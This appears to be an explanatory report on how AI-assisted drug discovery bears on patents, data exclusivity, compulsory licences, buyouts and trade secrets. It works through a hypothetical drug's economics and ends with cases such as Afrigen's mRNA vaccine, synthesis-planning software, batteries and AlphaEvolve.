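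These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the phase 1 rate runs from about 68% to 97%, so it includes the FDA's usual 70%. For phase 2, it runs from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs could succeed much less often than others or more than twice as often.

The comparison also depends on which industry average is used. Santoro compares the 40% success rate in phase 2 with an industry average of about 40% and sees no improvement. The data company PitchBook uses an average of 29% and does see an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

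The sample may also make AI look more successful than it is. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that companies choose what to disclose and are more willing to report successes than failures. AI companies have also tended to pick targets that other researchers had already validated, which lowers the risk however they design the molecule. The 75 candidates also include existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and some of these drugs had probably already passed safety tests.

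A newer count covers more drugs but provides less information about success. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference abstract that found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2, but a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it.

Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI roughly doubles a drug candidate's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if phase 3 success rates stay the same. But Santoro notes that the whole gain comes in phase 1. It therefore nearly halves the number of candidates a company must discover but saves much less on trials. On its own, it would reduce the $2.56 billion to around $2 billion rather than halve it.

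Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". That fairly describes the results so far, but trials lag years behind the technology, so the drugs that finished phase 2 by 2026 mostly came from much weaker AI systems than today's. Santoro thinks the harder problem is a lack of data. Chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data, whereas researchers only partly understand the causes of many diseases. Nobody yet knows whether better AI can overcome this problem.

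Cheap discovery could put more pressure on trials. *Uneven Frontiers*, a blog post by the drug company Formation Bio, reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while FDA approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares this to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one toll booth. Epstein and Niazi (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, want regulators to distinguish "a necessary trial from a ritual one". Regulators could shorten the wait by dropping trials that add little.

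### How much protection the invented drug would need

Ten years of monopoly profits on the hypothetical drug are worth about $1.56 billion on the day sales begin. Suppose the drug costs exactly that much to develop, split between discovery and trials in the same proportions as in DiMasi and colleagues' estimate.

| What AI changes | Development cost | Years of monopoly needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
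| Nothing | $1.56 billion | 10 |
| It halves the cost before trials | $1.23 billion | 7.4 |
| It also doubles success in trials | $0.61 billion | 3.4 |

The evidence so far, taken at face value, suggests a cost closer to $1.23 billion than to $0.61 billion. Even the evidence that AI makes discovery cheaper comes largely from the companies themselves. Insilico reports that it went from choosing a target to a finished drug candidate in about 18 months for roughly $2.6 million. IntuitionLabs found no independent study verifying such savings across companies. Insilico's comparison with a conventional programme costing more than $400 million is also doubtful, because DiMasi et al.'s estimate of $430 million in spending before trials includes the cost of failed candidates.

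Too little protection does more harm than too much. If the drug needed 7.4 years of protection and got ten, the extra 2.6 years of monopoly would lose benefit valued at about $170 million as of the day sales begin. If it got only 3.4 years, its profits would repay half the development cost, so no company would develop it and patients could lose up to $5 billion of benefit over 20 years. A government should therefore wait for evidence of better results in phase 2 and 3 trials before cutting protection deeply.

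A government could not shorten patents below the TRIPS minimum of 20 years from filing. It could reduce protections beyond that minimum, such as patent extensions and long periods of data exclusivity, unless a trade agreement requires them.

### Shorter exclusivity for drugs that AI helped to find

Ingrid Villarreal (2026), in *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*, proposes that the US Congress set tiers of regulatory exclusivity, the protection granted by the drug regulator, such as data exclusivity. Drugs for which AI had produced larger measurable savings would get shorter periods. *AI (Re)Defining Pharmaceutical Exclusivities* (2022) had earlier called for shorter periods, particularly for biologics, arguing that AI and other technologies had made trials faster and cheaper. But *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* describes development costs as still rising because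 trials are becoming more complex.

Tiers would not help patients while a drug had a valid patent. If the invented drug has ten years of patent protection left, cutting its data exclusivity from five years to three leaves its price at $550. The cut would matter only for drugs that already have the least protection because their patents are weak or missing. These may include drugs that AI designed with little human help.

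The savings are also hard to measure. The FDA does not record whether AI helped discover a drug, and nobody can observe what the same drug would have cost without it. Smaller rewards for AI-discovered drugs, like special licensing rules, would also give companies a reason to hide their use of AI or avoid it.

Suppose the invented drug had no patent and ten years of exclusivity, and AI saved $100 million but moved the drug into a tier with nine years. The profit from the tenth year is worth about $124 million on the day sales begin, so the company would do better to use the more expensive method.

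A government could avoid this problem by setting one period for all new drugs based on their average development cost, whether or not AI was involved. A company that used AI to spend less than the average would keep the difference. As cheaper methods spread, the average would fall and the government could shorten the period. Officials would need audited costs for failed drugs as well as successful ones, but companies have so far kept most of those figures confidential.

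### A short monopoly followed by licences

In *Reforming U.S. Patent Law to Enable Access to Essential Medicines* (2020), Elif Kavusturan suggests giving the developer a shorter monopoly and then letting competitors make the drug for a fee. Suppose the hypothetical drug costs $1.23 billion to develop and its monopoly ends after five years. Its owner would by then have earned about $880 million, discounted to the day sales began, and would need another $350 million to recover the development cost.

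A royalty of about $135 a course for the next five years would raise that money. Generic makers would charge $235, and about 765,000 people a year would buy the drug. The government could raise the same amount by extending the monopoly for another 2.4 years, but this would lose $176 million of benefit, compared with $31 million under the licences. The licences do less harm because most patients can still afford $235, and the rest value the drug at only a little more than it costs to make.

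But $135 is more than half the generic price, whereas Natco paid Bayer 7% for sorafenib. At 4% of the generic price, five years of licences would bring in only about $12 million, and the drug would not be worth developing. The plan works only if officials base the fee on the costs the developer still has to recover.

Kavusturan also suggests leaving some essential medicines that AI helped discover unpatented and paying for the research through prizes and tax incentives. A tax credit for trials would support the part of development that AI has not made much cheaper. The United States already offers one for rare-disease drugs under the Orphan Drug Act. Santoro suggests re-examining another part of that law, which lets a drug qualify if its developer cannot expect to recover its costs. Cheaper discovery could mean that fewer drugs pass that test.

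### Protecting the trials instead of the molecule

Syed would phase out drug patents and use a revised form of regulatory exclusivity to protect the trial data that show a drug is safe and effective. Only about one in a thousand candidate compounds reaches trials, but each attempt is fairly cheap, so he wants many researchers to be free to search at once. Trials are less risky but far more expensive, and generic makers can rely on the results without repeating them. Patents protect those results only indirectly, by protecting the compound.

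This would suit AI-discovered drugs well. The company that ran the trials would get the same protection however much of the design work AI had done. A company with thousands of untested molecules could not stop others from developing them. It would also address Garrison's concern that companies might abandon whole areas of research if AI made the resulting drugs unpatentable. He suggests that protection could depend on how much a company invested, which is easier to judge than how inventive it was.

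Existing data exclusivity would meet only part of this need. If the invented drug cost $1.23 billion and had no patent, the five years that the United States gives to chemical drugs would leave its developer about $350 million short. Eight years, the period the European Union has agreed on, would yield profits worth about $1.3 billion if it applied throughout the drug's market, just enough to cover the cost.

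Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (2026), also want to replace drug patents with exclusivity run by the FDA. They studied small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2014. Companies obtained more and more patents on each drug, but the average time before generic competition barely changed, because generic makers also brought more challenges.

The asthma drug Singulair had one patent, which kept generics out for about 14 years. Esbriet, a treatment for lung fibrosis, had 20 patents that would have protected it for almost 19 years, but a generic arrived after eight. Durvasula and Ouellette found no evidence that more patents were associated with better drugs or higher research costs. They estimate that patent lawsuits over such drugs cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year. A fixed period of protection would avoid much of that cost, and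 governments could adjust it more predictably as development costs changed.

Abolishing drug patents would break TRIPS, but a government could offer longer regulatory exclusivity to companies that agreed not to enforce their patents. In the United States, bills to replace patents with regulatory exclusivity were introduced between 2011 and 2016 and at one point had 95 cosponsors, split almost evenly between the two parties.

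Companies that discover drugs but cannot afford to test them would be worse off without patents. They rely on patents to attract investors, as IPKat argues, and to sell a drug before its last trials, as Nimbus did with zasocitinib. A small company would then have to rely on secrecy and contracts to stop a potential buyer from developing the molecule without paying.

Two companies might also run expensive trials of the same compound. Syed accepts that something must end the race when trials begin. The regulator could reserve a compound for the first company to start a phase 1 trial, as long as the company kept making progress. Because each trial costs about $4 million, few AI companies could afford to reserve thousands of compounds.

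### Would competition use up the savings?

Some economists oppose any weakening of exclusivity. Kristina Acri calls exclusivity "a load-bearing incentive for medical innovation" in an article that the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Op-Ed on Regulatory Exclusivity for Pharmaceutical Innovation* quotes. Companies may also not keep what they save by using AI. Santoro observes that competition is pushing down returns because so many companies can now design molecules with AI.

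Suppose the invented drug costs only $0.61 billion to develop but still gets ten years of protection, worth $1.56 billion. A second company could then afford to develop a similar drug. If the two split the profit evenly, each would earn about $780 million, more than it spent on development. Together they would have spent $1.23 billion, and patients would gain little unless the companies competed on price. The second company's spending would use up much of the saving from cheaper development. This is a poor reason to keep the longer protection, because the extra reward would mainly pay for a second set of trials.

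A better reason to keep the longer protection is that drugs for smaller markets need it. Suppose another drug costs the same to develop but has half as many patients and earns half the profit. Ten years of protection would be worth about $780 million, so the drug would be worth developing if it cost $0.61 billion but not if it cost $1.23 billion. At the lower cost, it would need 7.4 years of protection to repay the investment. If the government cut protection for every drug to 3.4 years, patients would get cheaper copies of the first drug sooner, but nobody would develop the one for the smaller market.

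### A fair royalty and a fair buyout price

A fair royalty should fall as the average cost of developing a drug, including the cost of failures, falls. Officials who based the royalty only on the $2.6 million that Insilico reports for finding its candidate would set it far too low, because the company also has to pay for trials and for candidates that fail. If the invented drug cost $1.23 billion to develop, that cost would justify a royalty of about $135 a course under a compulsory licence issued five years after launch. If it cost $0.61 billion, its owner would already have recovered its costs by then, and a royalty of a few dollars would be enough.

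The price of a voluntary buyout does not fall in the same way, because the owner compares the offer with its future profits, not with what it spent. If the invented drug had cost $0.61 billion to develop, bidders would still value its patent at about $1.6 billion. With Kremer's markup of two, the government would pay the owner about five times what the drug cost to develop.

Kremer based the markup on the gap between a drug's social and private value, which cheaper research does not close. But with cheaper research, companies would develop more of the worthwhile drugs without a markup, so there is less reason to pay one. Even then, the owner would be unlikely to accept less than $1.6 billion unless it expected a compulsory licence. If the law gave the drug only 7.4 years of protection, the patent would be worth $1.23 billion, and the government could buy it for that amount.

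An advance purchase commitment is easier to adjust because the funder sets its terms before the research begins. The funder could ask companies to bid the smallest top-up they would accept, and a company that expected AI to cut its costs could bid less.

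## Can these tools reach secret know-how and technologies other than drugs?

A compulsory licence or a patent buyout lets other companies use what a patent describes, but it doesn't give them any know-how the patent leaves out. Under the WTO's TRIPS agreement, countries may require applicants to disclose the best method they knew at the filing date. Even an honest disclosure would leave out what the company learned about production after filing.

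Secret know-how is rarely needed to copy a pill, because a chemist can buy the pill, analyse it and find a way to make it. The generic maker usually needs only a small study in healthy volunteers to show that the copy reaches the bloodstream as the original does. Antibodies are harder to copy because they are hundreds of times heavier than a typical drug molecule and are made by living cells. Small changes in temperature or nutrients can alter the sugars attached to an antibody, which can affect how well it works. Developing a copy commonly costs $100 million to $300 million, compared with a few million dollars for a simple pill.

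Suppose the invented drug were an antibody that other companies would need five years to copy without the owner's help. If a government bought the patent at launch, the price would stay at $550 for those five years, and the owner would still earn profits with a value at launch of about $880 million. The patent alone would therefore be worth only about $690 million to the owner, so a government that paid the full $1.6 billion should insist on receiving the manufacturing process as well.

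### Copying Moderna's vaccine

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how far a manufacturer can get without the originator's know-how. Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccines consist of mRNA, a genetic instruction for making a viral protein, inside tiny particles of fat. In May 2020 the WHO set up a pool for sharing COVID-19 technology, but the makers of these vaccines did not join. In June 2021 the WHO chose a South African group to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach other manufacturers to make it. The group included the biotech company Afrigen, the vaccine maker Biovac and the South African Medical Research Council.

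Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech did not respond to the WHO's request for help, according to *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine* (Cullinan, 2022). Afrigen chose to copy Moderna's vaccine because Moderna had said it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic. This temporarily gave Afrigen roughly what a free licence would have.

Afrigen's scientists started from a genetic sequence that Stanford researchers had made public, and they had a candidate vaccine within two months. KFF Health News' *Without Moderna, African Researchers Nearly Copy Its Vaccine* reports that they had made only microlitres of it. They still did not know the proportions of the different fats or the right conditions for mixing them with the mRNA. Martin Friede, who coordinated the project at the WHO, estimated that an approved vaccine would take 12 to 18 months with an experienced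 company's technology and data, and at least three years without them.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The WHO chooses the South African group |
| Early 2022 | Afrigen has a laboratory-scale candidate |
| April 2025 | The partners report that an animal safety study found no concerns |
| May 2026 | South Africa's regulator certifies Afrigen to make products for phase 1 and 2 trials |
| October 2026 | Biovac is still working on larger-scale production |

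The programme has stopped clinical development of the vaccine, according to the Medicines Patent Pool, which runs the programme with the WHO. It still uses the vaccine to teach the manufacturing method. By October 2026 it had completed four demonstrations for its partner companies, which want to make mRNA products for other diseases.

Five years is not a fair measure of how long copying takes, because demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, which made the work less urgent, and Afrigen also had to build a certified factory and train its staff. Still, the scientists copied the vaccine's published composition in months, while the production process took years, and nobody has shown that their version works in people.

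Patents could still become an obstacle once the partners have a product to sell. *The Future of Epidemic and Pandemic Vaccines* notes that Moderna's promise covered a limited number of countries, lasted only for the pandemic and may not be enforceable. The Medicines Patent Pool gives its partners information about patents but does not guarantee that they are free to sell their products. Herder and Benavides (2024), in *'Our project, your problem?'*, interviewed 35 people connected with the programme and found that its contracts contain only weak conditions on affordable prices.

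Price may be a problem even without such conditions. In *'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026), the partners' main challenge is persuading governments to buy products that will probably cost more than those of large, established companies. A purchase commitment could help with this, but a licence could not.

### Can a government demand a trade secret?

TRIPS protects secret business information against dishonest conduct, such as breaking a contract or persuading someone else to break one. It does not stop a competitor from working out the same information independently. A trade secret is weaker than a patent in this respect, although it can last much longer.

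TRIPS sets conditions for compulsory licences on patents in Article 31 but has no matching list for trade secrets. Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025) argues that countries already have the right to compel access to know-how. Drug companies would probably dispute this, and no WTO panel appears to have settled it. Under US law, the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, that they can be property.

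Competition authorities can also require a company to share know-how, either as a remedy for abusing its market position or as a condition of a merger. But an order binds only companies that the country's courts can reach, so South Africa, for example, could not have forced engineers in Massachusetts to explain how they mixed the fats.

Even a cooperative company cannot put everything its staff know into a document. Friede told Herder and Benavides that an earlier WHO programme on flu vaccines had relied on retired experts, who "got very tired going around the world teaching the same process". That experience led the WHO to set up a central training hub. mRNA vaccines were so new in 2021 that there were few retired experts in making them.

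The WHO's Pandemic Agreement does little to change this. Some developing countries wanted a way to compel companies in other countries to share trade secrets, while the European Union wanted to define technology transfer as voluntary. The dispute nearly prevented an agreement, according to the Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Negotiators settled it with a footnote that defines transfer "as mutually agreed" to mean transfer undertaken willingly, and that leaves countries' rights under other treaties unchanged.

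Article 11 of the agreement therefore encourages companies to share manufacturing information but does not force them to. It also contains what negotiators called a peace clause, which requires countries to respect one another's use of compulsory licences that comply with TRIPS. The clause could help a country in Thailand's or Colombia's position, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

Article 9.5 could do more in practice. It requires each country to develop policies on access terms in publicly funded research contracts for pandemic products (WHO, 2025). Those terms may include affordable prices, access to technology and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A funder could also require the company it funds to give its process documents to a second manufacturer and train that manufacturer's staff.

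None of this is in force. In November 2026 members reaffirmed that they aim to finish the annex on pathogen data in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it can take effect.

### What a company could hide about an AI discovery

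A company that cannot patent an AI-made invention, for example because no human conceived it, may keep it secret. A government would then have no patent to license or buy. How much this matters depends on whether the secret is the discovery itself, the process for making it or the AI model that found it.

| | Usual protection | What a government could compel |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery, such as a molecule and its use | A patent, if valid, and data exclusivity | A licence to the patent |
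| The manufacturing process | Secrecy, and sometimes patents | A licence to the patents, and the secrets only if national law allows it |
| The AI model | Secrecy, and copyright in its code | Possibly access, as a remedy under competition law |

A company cannot sell a drug and keep its active ingredient secret, because regulators and doctors need to know what it is. Without a patent, data exclusivity would be the main legal barrier to copying the drug.

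Secrecy about manufacturing is a bigger problem, particularly for an antibody such as GB-0895. An AI system might find growing conditions that double the yield, and nobody could discover them by analysing the finished product. The European Commission wanted its crisis licence to cover such information, but the final regulation does not cover it.

A generic maker does not need the model that found a drug, but access to the model matters to researchers looking for new drugs. Forcing the model's owner to hand over a copy would be drastic, because the recipient could use it for many purposes besides medicine and a government could not easily take the copy back. Ordering the owner to run particular searches for other researchers, for a fee, would reveal less.

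Companies can also hide compounds they never develop and experiments that fail, so other researchers may repeat the work. A funder could pay for these results, but buyers want to see a secret before agreeing on a price, and once they have seen it, the seller has little left to sell. Louis Daguerre had similar trouble finding buyers for his photographic instructions. An auction like Kremer's would make the problem worse, since several companies would need to inspect the secret to bid.

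Some secrets may be worth less than their owners hope. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of producing scientific ideas to approach zero while physical tests remain expensive. If many companies can generate the same promising molecule, keeping it secret achieves little. The test results would still be valuable, and a funder could pay for the tests on the condition that the results are published.

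### Software that finds another way to make a drug

AI could also make secrets and process patents easier to get around. Synthesis-planning software starts with a molecule and works backwards to cheap ingredients, proposing a reaction for each step. Klucznik and colleagues (2018) used the program Chematica to plan syntheses of eight molecules of medical interest, and chemists carried out all eight plans successfully in the laboratory.

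A year later, Karol Molga, Piotr Dittwald and Bartosz Grzybowski used Chematica to plan routes around the patented ways of making three drugs already on the market: the antibiotic linezolid, the diabetes drug sitagliptin and the cancer drug panobinostat. The method identifies the chemical bonds that are central to the patented routes and prevents the program from breaking them as it works backwards from the drug. The program then has to find ingredients that already contain those bonds, which leads it to a different route. The published routes were computer plans, which do not show that a factory could make the drugs this way at a competitive cost.

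Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing the supply chain of umifenovir and other antiviral drugs*, tested a similar idea in the laboratory. They wanted alternative ingredients for 12 possible COVID-19 treatments in case the usual ones ran short. They told the software, by then renamed Synthia, to avoid lists of ingredients from published and patented routes. They made the antiviral umifenovir by four of the proposed routes. The project took nine weeks.

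The chemists had to correct the software in several places. In one route, the published conditions for the first reaction gave a yield of 20%, which they raised to 47%. A later step produced mostly unwanted compounds until they added a chlorine atom to steer the reaction. They also warned that commercial production would need more development. The software saved them much of the search, but they still had to acquire the know-how by experiment.

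Newer systems use language models, which can follow a chemist's instructions in ordinary words. *Synthelite* (2025) describes a system that can plan a route around a request, such as forming a particular ring late in the process. *Project Ariadne* (2026) presents a model that accepts constraints on the starting material or the number of steps. It needs other tools to predict reaction conditions and write laboratory procedures.

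*Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most ambitious results. Its system, SynthEx, writes its own chemical steps instead of choosing them from a library of known reactions, then checks and repairs its plans. Expert chemists who did not know which plans came from SynthEx rated its key steps about as highly as those in published human syntheses. For one compound, its route was much the same as one published after the underlying model's training had ended. Nobody has yet tested SynthEx's routes in a laboratory.

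Armstrong and colleagues have put more than 3,000 SynthEx routes online. Publishing so many could also help copiers, because a company cannot get a valid patent on a route that is already public.

A new way to make a drug doesn't get around a patent on the drug itself. A generic maker would still need a compulsory licence, a buyout or the patent's expiry before it could sell the product. Until 2005, India patented only the processes for making drugs, so software like this would have let a company there copy almost any pill. Today it is most useful after the main patent has ended, when process patents and secrets could otherwise delay competition. It offers little help with antibodies, which cells make from a genetic sequence. To copy one, a company would need AI that could predict how cells behave in a large tank, and many experiments to check the predictions.

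### Chips, clean air and atomic energy

The rules on compulsory licences cover patents in every field, but they are stricter for semiconductors. Under Article 31, a government may license semiconductor patents, including any on AI-designed chips, only for public non-commercial use or to correct conduct that a court or agency has found anti-competitive. It could authorise chips for computers in public hospitals, but could not license a commercial chipmaker merely because prices were high or because the chipmaker had invented an improvement, as Biokhimik had for dolutegravir.

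The United States has tended to oppose compulsory licences on medicines abroad, but its own laws allow them in some other fields. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a federal court can order a patent holder to license technology that another company needs to meet certain emission limits. The attorney general must first find that no reasonable alternative exists and that withholding the licence could seriously reduce competition. No court appears to have ordered such a licence.

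The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went further by letting the Atomic Energy Commission declare an important nuclear patent to be "affected with the public interest", after which companies could apply to use it for a reasonable royalty. But Congress limited this power to patents applied for before September 1979, so it now covers almost none. The same law bars patents on inventions useful only in nuclear weapons and lets inventors seek a payment instead. This payment resembles a prize more than a licence, and shows that a government can reward an invention without letting its owner control who uses it.

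### Climate technology and products with many patents

Developing countries have asked for similar powers over clean technology. Before the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, some proposed easier compulsory licences, modelled on the Doha Declaration. The US House of Representatives voted 432 to 0 that June for a policy of opposing any climate treaty that weakened patents. The Paris Agreement of 2015 promotes technology transfer but does not mention intellectual property.

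The case for special licences is weaker for clean energy than for medicines. The legal scholar John Barton studied solar power, wind power and biofuels in 2007 and concluded that patents were unlikely to block developing countries' access, because many companies sold competing technologies. A patient with a particular cancer may have only one suitable drug, but an electricity company can usually choose among several kinds of solar panel.

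One exception arose in the 1990s, when Indian companies wanted to make HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not damage the ozone layer. The technology's owner asked for $25 million, or else a majority stake in a joint venture or limits on exports, according to a study by Jayashree Watal. A compulsory licence might have improved the companies' bargaining position, but they would still have had to learn the production process.

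Batteries show that much of a technology's value can lie outside its patents. The main patents on lithium iron phosphate, a cheap material for electric car batteries, had expired by about 2022. Their owners had earlier let Chinese companies use them without royalties for batteries sold in China, so those companies had years of manufacturing practice by the time companies elsewhere could start without a licence. Companies elsewhere still needed the know-how, and in July 2025 China restricted exports of the technology for making the material.

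Chips and batteries also combine inventions from many owners. If a battery used 30 patented inventions and a government set a royalty of 4% of the price for each, the royalties would total 120% of the price. Buying one of the 30 patents would achieve little, because any other owner could still block production. This is why electronics companies pool their patents or license them to one another.

Finding all the relevant patents can be hard, even for a medicine. Medicines Law & Policy's *European Parliament legislative resolution of 13 March 2024* notes that some patents on a complex drug never mention the final product. The American government can avoid this difficulty by using patents without the owners' permission, because the owners must then come forward themselves. It used this power dozens of times during the pandemic. The power would suit an AI-designed battery for military vehicles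 better than a licence for each patent, but it would not help a company selling cars to the public.

AI may increase the number of patents on a product by finding many small improvements to it. It could also produce so many alternative materials that no single patent matters much. Tomašev and colleagues note that computers have predicted millions of new crystal structures, which researchers must still make and test. A funder that wants a cheaper battery may therefore get more from paying for tests and publishing the results than from buying patents on untested materials.

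### Why a theorem needs no licence

These tools are unnecessary for published pure mathematics. Under Article 9 of the TRIPS Agreement, copyright does not extend to "mathematical concepts as such". European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, and American courts treat them as abstract ideas that nobody can own. A company can patent a particular machine or industrial process that uses a theorem, but everyone else may use the theorem for other purposes. Copying a theorem costs almost nothing and requires no manufacturing know-how.

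In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone who read the result could use it the same day.

AlphaEvolve had also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google had been using the method for more than a year before announcing it. During that time, nobody outside the company could have asked for a licence, because they did not know the method existed.
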